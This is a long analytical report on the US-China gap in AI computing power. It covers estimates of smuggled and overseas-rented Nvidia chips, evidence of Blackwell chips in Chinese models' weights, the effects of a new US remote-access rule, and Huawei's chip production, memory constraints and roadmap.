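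Jensen Huang disagrees, arguing on a podcast in April that China already has enough compute to build frontier AI. He said China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips and has cheap energy, so it could connect many more chips. ChinaTalk answers that mainstream chips include the ones in cars and washing machines, which are useless for training AI. Huang also had a commercial reason to play down the effect of selling chips to China. His point about quantity is stronger for Huawei's AI chips, which the company does connect in very large numbers, but China cannot make enough of them.

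The gap was widening until the end of 2025, at least in owned chips, as Epoch AI found that China's share of these had fallen over time. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. The official Chinese count grew 2.5-fold in the year to September, close to the 2.6-fold growth of compute worldwide. IDC and Inspur's figure of 1.9-fold growth would mean that China kept falling behind. Spending does not suggest a widening gap. Heffernan cites projections that capital spending in 2026 will be $764 billion for the large American technology companies and $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts, with spending in both groups growing at around 80% a year. But Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best chips, so their money buys less compute.

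The gap will probably widen in 2027. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold again and China's only 1.9-fold, a tenfold gap becomes nearly fourteenfold. The Institute for Progress made its projection before the November rule, and 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents it expected China to add were in overseas data centres. If the rule stopped all of that overseas growth and nothing replaced it, the gap would be about seventeenfold. Huawei is unlikely to make up the difference that soon, since the Council on Foreign Relations expects its output to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

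American companies are also short of chips, which limits how fast they can increase their lead. TSMC cannot make enough for them, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), and a new factory takes two to four years to build. Chips for China use the same limited capacity. When H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia used the TSMC capacity to make its newest chips, Vera Rubin, for American customers.

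## How much do smuggled and rented chips add?

Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad make up two-fifths to half of China's compute in the estimates that include both. Washington can cut off access to rented chips within months but cannot take back chips already in China.

### Smuggled chips

Every smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supply chain and reaches a buyer in China, usually through a dealer. Epoch AI therefore estimated smuggling in two ways, from the chips leaving supply chains and from the chips on sale in China. The two estimates should roughly agree.

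To estimate how many chips were smuggled, Epoch AI listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 that indictments or investigative reporters had made public, leaving out shipments known to have failed. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro, an American server maker, and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, together account for nearly 90% of the total.

Epoch AI then lowered the list's total because some allegations may be false and some missing chips may never have reached China, and raised it because most smuggling probably goes undetected. Nobody knows what share is detected, so Epoch AI used research on other crimes as a guide. Authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI chose 25% as its middle value, with a range of 10% to 80%. If every allegation were true and the list held a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total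 would be 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate is about 530,000 after discounting for possible false allegations and chips that may not have reached China.

For the Chinese market, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch AI allowed for 38 to 150. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and its range is about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI raised the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the US had blocked sales of the H20 and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. It also allowed for buyers who arrange their own imports. The resulting median is 700,000, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

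Epoch AI combined the calculations in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with each uncertain input drawn at random from its range. Epoch averaged the results, giving more weight to the calculation from indictments. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That interval is probably too narrow because averaging cancels errors only when they are independent, and the calculations rely on some of the same press investigations and probably count some of the same chips.

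Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had earlier estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000, about a fifth higher. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, at about 159,000 for Epoch AI and 103,000 for CNAS, because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were old A100s. ChinaTalk's estimate of 450,000 through 2025 started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI also took much of its dealer calculation from CNAS, so the three estimates support one another less than independent estimates would.

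SemiAnalysis has a much higher estimate. It believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Tom's Hardware converts this into about 2.1 million chips if all were H200s, or 1.5 million if all were the more powerful B200s. That would be 2.1 million to about 3.8 million H100-equivalents. However, SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count, and there are fewer chips if its power figure includes cooling and the rest of the servers. Its estimate also covers part of 2026. The upper end of the conversion is best treated as a ceiling.

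The known cases are large, but courts have tested few of them. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other people over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that $510 million of those servers went on to China, where Alibaba obtained them. In Taiwan, prosecutors accuse nine people of exporting 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips without permission, and say 74 of the servers reached China.

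Megaspeed's case is harder to measure. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as chips that may have gone to China. DonanımHaber's later article *Jensen Huang'ın ayrılışında Çin'e kaçırılan milyarlarca dolarlık çiplerin etkisi olabilir*, citing The Information, alleges that about 240,000 chips were diverted, worth up to $7.5 billion. ChinaTalk gives the reported value of all the Nvidia chips Megaspeed bought as at least $7.5 billion, so the larger allegation would mean that nearly all of them went to China. That is hard to reconcile with the 86,000 chips Nvidia found.

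American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

Some of the best evidence that restricted chips are in China comes from loan applications. Companies in a network around Alice Huang pledged 193 Nvidia servers in a Shanghai data centre as security for loans, according to ServerNews' *Китайскую любовницу Дженсена Хуанга связали с контрабандой чипов NVIDIA в КНР*, which cites a Bloomberg investigation. Berlinski's *The Serial Number* describes another filing from the same site that listed a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips by its serial number. The borrowers had little reason to hide the chips, since selling them is legal inside China. The filings prove that restricted chips reached China, but they cover too few chips to help estimate the total.

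A smuggled chip is often less useful for training than a rented one, because many smuggled chips arrive in small lots. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Chinese companies have still built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, but industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal (republished in the Hindustan Times) that these clusters fall far short of what Chinese developers need for training.

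### Chips rented abroad

The rental trade is concentrated in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk examined Epoch AI's records of foreign data centres with links to Chinese tenants and found that three Johor sites held about 94% of the compute. DayOne runs two of them and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam.

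Analysts mostly have to infer who the tenants are. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from one unnamed customer, which it describes as a global technology company known for short videos. ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance was also set to use 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026). Those chips are equivalent to about 90,000 H100s. Tencent had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, but Oracle cancelled the deal in early November after American officials objected.

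The sites in Johor and Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If Chinese companies now rent about 1.2 million in large clusters, as ChinaTalk estimates, only about half a million of those would have existed at the start of the year. That is consistent with an Epoch AI estimate, cited in Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, which would be at most about 690,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's April figure of just over a million rented may therefore have been too high at the time.

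Some chips may appear in both the smuggling and rental estimates. Megaspeed at one point planned to rent space from Bridge in Malaysia. If an analyst counts a chip there as rented but it has gone to China, it belongs only in the smuggling estimate.

Before the November rule, SemiAnalysis expected the large Chinese technology companies to double their overseas leasing by 2029, to almost 4 gigawatts. By comparison, it expected data centres in the United States to have 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

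### Blackwell fingerprints in Chinese models

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the research group Unemployment Labs, published evidence that leading Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips. He found it in the model weights the companies had released.

Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers from a generator that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. The chip shares this job among its processing units, so the number of units affects where in the model each number ends up. Blackwell chips have either 148 or 152 units. Training changes most of the starting numbers, but a few survive, such as those reserved for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for any that would reproduce the surviving numbers.

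Kasanmascheff then tested the matches on real chips. *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that a B300, a Blackwell chip, exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An H100 reproduced the surviving numbers in the older DeepSeek-V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's numbers, and changing the seed by one eliminated the match. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

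DePue found Blackwell patterns in six models: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. A specially configured AMD chip could leave a similar pattern. DePue ruled out that explanation for V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five.

The fingerprint identifies the chip that created the starting numbers. A developer could then have trained the model on other hardware, although that would be odd. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), DePue's group wrote that its findings support "without proving" the inference that the models were trained on Blackwell chips. The weights also can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law.

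None of the four companies appears to have replied. The news site New Runtime noted on 14 November that the published code covered only five sets of weights and left out DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he has not named them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. Still, an exact match of 445 rows is very unlikely to be chance, and anyone with a B300 can try to reproduce it.

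In February an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were believed to be in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. That would mean they were smuggled. In July Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Neither official published evidence.

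DePue's group also estimated how many chips the final training runs needed, though it said it was not confident in the numbers. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) gives about 4,500 Blackwell chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 12,000 for the five largest runs together. Those 12,000 chips are about 30,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of China's total. Developers use far more chips overall, because they also run experiments and serve customers. But if these estimates are roughly right, China has smuggled enough chips for final runs of this size many times over, provided enough of them are in one place.

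### How much the November rule could take away

ChinaTalk modelled how much the remote-access rule, if it works, would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given level of compute. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. It doesn't estimate the effect on the quality of Chinese AI models, which could suffer less.

Each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would put China's frontier compute a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half of it would therefore set China back five or six months, and stopping all of it a little under a year.

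How much rented compute the rule stops depends on how much it legally covers, how many licences BIS grants, and how much gets through illegally. ChinaTalk believes the rule covers nearly all the rented clusters analysts can see. Multiplying the three factors roughly shows how sensitive the result is to them. The inputs below are illustrative and not ChinaTalk's.

| Share covered by the rule | Share of that licensed | Share of the rest that leaks | Share stopped | Delay by end of 2028 |
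|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 10% | 77% | about 8 months |
| 95% | 30% | 30% | 47% | about 5 months |
| 95% | 50% | 50% | 24% | 2 to 3 months |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 20% | about 2 months |

The last row shows what could happen if BIS read the exemption for recommender systems broadly. DayOne's largest customer is probably a short-video company, and recommending videos is a large part of its business.

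The US government seems unlikely to enforce the rule strictly. ChinaTalk notes that a week after BIS issued it, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to bring Huang back. The rule's legal basis is also in doubt. Months before it appeared, a Baker McKenzie lawyer said it was "widely acknowledged" that the Commerce Department could not enforce a restriction on remote access, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. However, Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most remote access by Chinese laboratories. Because of the rule, bankers are already reconsidering whether to finance Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, planned to buy for ByteDance's use. The rule can deter businesses even if its legal basis is weak, because a data centre that defies BIS risks losing access to new chips.

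Chinese companies are also looking for computing power in American data centres, which the rule does not yet cover, and in European ones, which it does, through local companies with no obvious ties to China. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that such arrangements would be risky and that clusters big enough to train a new model would be hard to find. American data centres could become the bigger gap if BIS leaves the rule as it is.

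The rule does not cover chips already in China. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Feng that China's ability to train larger models will depend partly on how much computing power developers can get from the Nvidia chips they already have. He thinks Moonshot and Alibaba rely most on foreign data centres, while other developers use a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. But a stockpile cannot grow with demand, and by 2028 today's chips will be several years old.

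The strictest version of the rule would also have drawbacks for Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sets out the argument that leaving cloud access alone lets the US government see what Chinese companies are doing, keeps them as customers and preserves the threat of cutting them off later. Carrying out that threat would leave Washington with less to bargain with.

### Delays since the rule

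Two Chinese developers, or people familiar with them, have reported delays. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the company said that the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. But the rule took effect only on 19 November, and the same person partly blamed the delay on American companies getting better at blocking distillation. Zhipu's case is therefore weak evidence of what the rule has done so far.

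Moonshot's case is stronger. It rents the computing power it uses to train its models, prefers foreign suppliers, and has released a major model every six months since July 2025. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all foreign access, and a person with knowledge of its operations said that capacity inside China could not fill the gap. On that estimate, Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027, about six months late. The forecast is for a complete cut-off, and operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February to get a licence.

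Shortages were already slowing Chinese developers before November. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions shortly after releasing Kimi K3 in July because it could not serve everyone. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read to free chips for training.

### The gap with these chips counted

The Institute for Progress estimate of 4.6 million H100-equivalents for China in 2026 includes about 2.5 million that were bought legally or made by Chinese factories. The five largest American owners will probably have 36 to 46 million by the end of the year. The table compares those holdings with several Chinese totals and gives the compute lag at the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year.

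| Chinese chips counted | Total (millions of H100-equivalents) | American advantage | Compute lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and Chinese-made only | 2.5 | 14 to 18 times | about 35 months |
| Plus rented | 3.6 | 10 to 13 times | about 31 months |
| Plus rented and smuggled, central estimates | 4.6 | 8 to 10 times | about 27 months |
| High rented estimate, Epoch AI's high end for smuggling | 6.3 | 6 to 7 times | about 24 months |
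| High rented estimate, SemiAnalysis's ceiling for smuggling | 7.8 | 5 to 6 times | about 21 months |

The high estimate for rented chips is 1.5 million, which matches the 30% of Chinese compute that Hutong Research attributes to remote access. Epoch AI's high estimate of 1.6 million smuggled chips runs only through the end of 2025, so the table adds 0.7 million for 2026. That addition is based on the 276,000 chips that the Institute for Progress assumed smugglers would move this year, counted at Blackwell speeds, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

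At the central estimates, smuggling and renting cut the American compute advantage almost in half and shorten China's lag by about eight months. At the high estimates, they cut the advantage to about a third of what it would otherwise be, but China is still almost two years behind in compute. For smuggling alone to close the remaining gap, the true number of smuggled chips would have to be about ten times SemiAnalysis's highest estimate.

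Smuggled and rented chips matter more for future growth than for the current total. The Institute for Progress estimated that if the United States exported no AI chips to China in 2026 and smugglers moved none, America would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced that year as China. Closing both channels would therefore widen the gap every year until Chinese factories could make enough chips to replace the lost supply.

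## Can Huawei and China's chip industry close the gap?

Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips, trails Nvidia in both the number of chips it makes and the performance of each. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By these estimates, Nvidia's output of compute will be about 26 times Huawei's, because it will make about four times as many chips and its average chip will do six to seven times as much arithmetic. Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestically produced AI compute, so including the other Chinese designers changes the comparison little.

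### Performance per chip

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does 2 petaflops (2 million billion operations a second) on 4-bit numbers, compared with 13.5 for Nvidia's B300. On 8-bit numbers it does about half as much as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei sells the same processor with two kinds of memory. The 950PR has slow memory and suits the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's prompt. The 950DT has memory about as fast as the H100's and half as fast as the B300's, so it is better for training and for writing answers. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 about $40,000, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and about the same memory speed per dollar.

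The 950 is weaker than Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, which counts as about 0.8 H100-equivalents. McGuire takes this step back as a sign that Chinese factories struggle to make powerful chips. TSMC made the processors for many of the 910Cs, whereas the 950 relies mostly on SMIC, China's leading foundry. Huawei also shrank each of the two processor dies (pieces of silicon) in a chip from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. A single defect can ruin a die, so the share of dies that work falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same density of defects:

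share of dies that work = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

That means about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies work, compared with 18% of 665-square-millimetre ones. At those rates, the smaller dies give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, the disc on which a factory makes many dies at once.

Huawei's deeper problem is transistor density. Foundries name their processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. Without EUV machines, SMIC must print the finest layers in several passes on older machines. Each pass slows production and adds a chance of error. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at 5–7 nanometre-class processes until at least 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's next chip, Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase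 density by only about 20%, and TSMC is also improving, so Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last.

Huawei can still put larger dies, or more of them, into each chip, and its plans depend mostly on doing so. In September 2026 it brought those plans forward. The 960DT, a successor built for training, is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) puts the 960 series three quarters ahead of schedule.

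The new dates make some published forecasts too pessimistic about Huawei. McGuire and Epoch AI both expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, because they compared Nvidia's new chips with the Ascend 950. DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var* (2026) reports that the 960DT will do 4 petaflops on 4-bit numbers. Rubin does 35, so the gap would be about ninefold, still wider than today's. The 960PR, at 8 petaflops, would cut it to a little over fourfold, but its memory is only a quarter as fast as the 960DT's. The 960 figures are preliminary ones from Huawei, which may change them before launch.

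### Memory and the number of chips

SMIC can make far more processors than Huawei can use. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) calculated in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that millions of Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, while SMIC's advanced factories were on course for 60,000 a month in 2026. Huawei is instead short of high-bandwidth memory. In the 2025 trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on this memory but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

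Until now Huawei has relied on foreign parts. TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained in breach of the controls. Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, including 7 million in the few weeks between the announcement of the memory controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of this stock in 2026.

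Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 groups Huawei's chips by the memory they use. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile, and memory smuggled in 2025 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | about 120,000 |
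| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | about 40,000 |

Without foreign memory, Huawei's output this year would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's. Three-quarters of that would be 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training. The smuggling figures are the least certain, since Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei concedes it cannot meet demand.

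ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, has to replace the foreign stock. It plans to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory, by the end of 2026. Only 20% to 30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, which carries a Reuters report. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. CXMT must have customers desperate for the memory if it is starting production with such a low yield. Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs climbed.

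CXMT could begin large-scale production of its HBM3E memory in 2027. Alibaba's chip subsidiary and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, are already testing the memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Huawei will therefore have to share the supply.

### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI's September 2026 model estimates that if Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia would make almost 100 million. Huawei's share would stay near 1% throughout the forecast. The model calculates how many Ascend chips Huawei could equip with the memory it gets. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. XMC, a much smaller Chinese supplier, adds about a tenth as much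 memory as CXMT. After subtracting manufacturing losses, the model assumes Huawei gets 75% of the working memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028.

Although that share stays steady, the cause of the gap changes. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so its total compute is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 CXMT's expansion cuts Nvidia's memory advantage to 11-fold, but Nvidia then has nine times as much compute per gigabyte, so the total gap is still about 100-fold. More Chinese memory therefore helps Huawei less each year unless its processors improve too.

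The 960DT may even make the shortage worse for a while. It has 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects this year, but only twice the computing power. If memory limits production, the same supply of memory would yield a third less computing power in 960DTs than in 950DTs, although each 960DT has much faster memory and would probably train models better.

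Epoch AI also examined two cases more favourable to Huawei. In one, Huawei smuggles ten times as much memory in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. This would raise its output to about 11% of Nvidia's, but it would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible. In the other, China expands its memory industry faster than most analysts expect, and by the end of 2030 it devotes 18 times as many wafers to high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. That would be a smaller percentage of Nvidia's 2030 output, because Nvidia will have grown by then.

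For its 2030 case, Epoch AI assumed that the Ascend 980, which Huawei plans for 2029, would run at 16 petaflops on 4-bit numbers, which implies about 8 on 8-bit numbers. Huawei has since announced 28 petaflops on 4-bit numbers and 7.2 on 8-bit numbers. The announced speeds would lower the 2030 result by about a tenth in H100-equivalents, which are based on 8-bit speed, but raise it by three-quarters for work that 4-bit numbers can handle.

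Other estimates for 2026 are close to Epoch AI's or lower:

| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese memory only | 250,000–300,000 | about 1% |
| McGuire, middle case | 1 million | about 2% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | under 4% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4% |

The share in the first row uses Epoch AI's total for Nvidia. Patel and colleagues estimated so few chips in September 2025 because they expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of that year and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI thinks Huawei had enough foreign memory left for several hundred thousand more 910Cs, and it also counts the 750,000 950PRs, which use slower memory. McGuire started from public reports of how many chips Huawei could make, doubled those numbers for his high case, and did not model memory. He forecasts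 that Huawei's share will fall to 1% or 2% in 2027 because he assumes that Huawei doubles the number of chips it makes while Nvidia increases both the number and the power of its own.

Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that the Institute for Progress puts Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of the whole American industry's in 2026. McGuire, Feith and SemiAnalysis all favour keeping or tightening the controls, and Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's memory forecasts, so the estimates may share a bias. But the bias would have to be enormous to matter, because Huawei would need to make six or seven times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates to match even a quarter of Nvidia's output this year.

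### Ways to catch up faster

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips, all of which can exchange data with one another at full speed. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins up to 8,192. On paper, it does as much 4-bit arithmetic as about 1,200 B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks. But Huawei cannot link that many chips to one another at full speed, so data travelling between distant chips passes through shared connections that may be congested. Its systems work best when software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei does not publish measurements of how much this slows its systems.

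Linking chips also does not increase their number. Huawei says it can build clusters of up to a million chips, according to El Cronista's *Huawei acelera el desarrollo de sus chips para centros de cómputo* (2026). A million-chip cluster would use two-thirds of the Ascends Huawei will make this year. Large clusters are therefore more useful to a single laboratory that needs many chips in one place than to China as a whole.

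Better software would get more from each chip. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, is much more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, although its rated speed is about 80% of the H100's. Perfect software would raise the 910C's real performance by about a third, a useful gain but small compared with the 26-fold gap in output. Epoch AI thinks the gains could compound, since Chinese laboratories that switch to Ascend will find its faults and help Huawei fix them.

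In September 2026 DeepSeek published software libraries it had built for the Ascend 950 with Huawei's help. DeepSeek says one of them does matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, at up to 99.8% of the chip's theoretical speed (Mynavi News, *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化*, 2026). It measured the speed of another library, which handles communication between chips, on an experimental system it had tuned by hand (Exame, *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips*, 2026). Tests of single components show little about the speed of a full training run, in which chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

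Huawei's boldest plan, LogicFolding, stacks one layer of processor circuits on another to fit more transistors on a chip without finer printing. Huawei hopes to reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process this way by 2031. Chinese companies are strong in chip assembly, and the US does not control most of the tools for bonding layers together. Huawei started with small phone chips because a defect in either layer can ruin the whole stack. If 70% of phone-sized dies work, about half of the two-layer stacks made from them would work. At the same density of defects, only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work.

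Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with stacked logic in 2030, two years after Nvidia's Feynman chips, which should stack much denser layers. Huawei could be earlier. City News Service reports that the Ascend 970 and 980, due in 2028 and 2029, will have a new "Tao architecture". The large jump in speed planned for the 980 would be easier to explain if it stacked its logic. But Huawei also uses the name Tao (or tau) for its whole effort to cut delays in computing systems, so the name alone is weak evidence of stacking.

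China is also trying to build its own lithography machines. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) describes a state-backed effort, led by Huawei, that has probably produced EUV light in a prototype. Reuters, which revealed the prototype in December 2025, does not expect production machines before 2030. *Innovation under Pressure* suggests they could come somewhat sooner, because former ASML engineers are helping and some industry observers believe the work is further along than Reuters reported.

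Besides a light source, a working process needs extremely precise mirrors, coatings that react to EUV light, nearly flawless masks (the stencils that carry a chip's pattern) and machines to draw those masks, for which China has no proven supplier. SMIC is testing a Chinese machine of the older type, probably for 28-nanometre chips. SMIC already has enough ASML machines for its 7-nanometre lines, so a home-made replacement would protect its production from tighter controls more than it would increase Huawei's output.

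### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

American Affairs makes the strongest case that the export controls help Chinese toolmakers. Before October 2022, Chinese chip factories bought foreign machines because Chinese ones were worse. Once Washington restricted the foreign machines, the factories had to buy Chinese ones and help improve them. The article forecasts that by 2028 any new Chinese factory will be able to run with half its tools made in China, which nobody in the industry would have thought possible in 2022. This is good evidence that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win.

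Feith replies that Beijing wanted independence long before the controls, and that China came to dominate high-speed rail, solar panels and batteries without comparable American restrictions. He argues that easing the controls would help China's chip industry rather than stop it. His examples show that China can build an industry without this kind of pressure, but not that the pressure has no effect.

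Both can be right, because the controls seem to have sped up Chinese toolmaking and slowed Chinese AI chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory, compared with about 300,000 using only Chinese memory. Improvements in Chinese tools have not come close to making up for that loss. If decisive AI arrives before 2030, the loss of chips will probably matter more than the gain in tools. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Wall Street Journal that losing access to American chips could make Chinese companies take chip development more seriously, but that progress would "take a while".

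Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market does not by itself show that the gap is closing, because a domestic supplier's share also rises when its foreign competitors can sell less. In ChinaTalk's April count, Chinese-made chips accounted for about 900,000 of the country's 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 32%. If every foreign chip disappeared from that count, the Chinese-made share would rise to 100%, while China's share of the world's compute would fall from a seventh to about a twentieth. Market share in China does affect Nvidia's revenue and whether Chinese programmers learn Nvidia's software or Huawei's. But Feith warns that selling chips to gain that share would help Chinese cloud companies compete with American ones in other countries.

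### Training a frontier model on Huawei's chips

Chinese companies already run finished models on Ascend chips at scale. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its V4.1-Flash model on the Ascend 950, which it says matches the world's best systems in speed and cost, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Training is harder because thousands of chips must stay synchronized for weeks, and one slow or broken chip can delay the rest.

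DeepSeek's first serious attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. Even with help from engineers Huawei sent, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for the model, R2, and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also reported in 2025 that using Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model.

Since then Huawei has handled parts of training. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). DeepSeek had already pre-trained the model, a stage that needs far more chips at once. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training as a whole.

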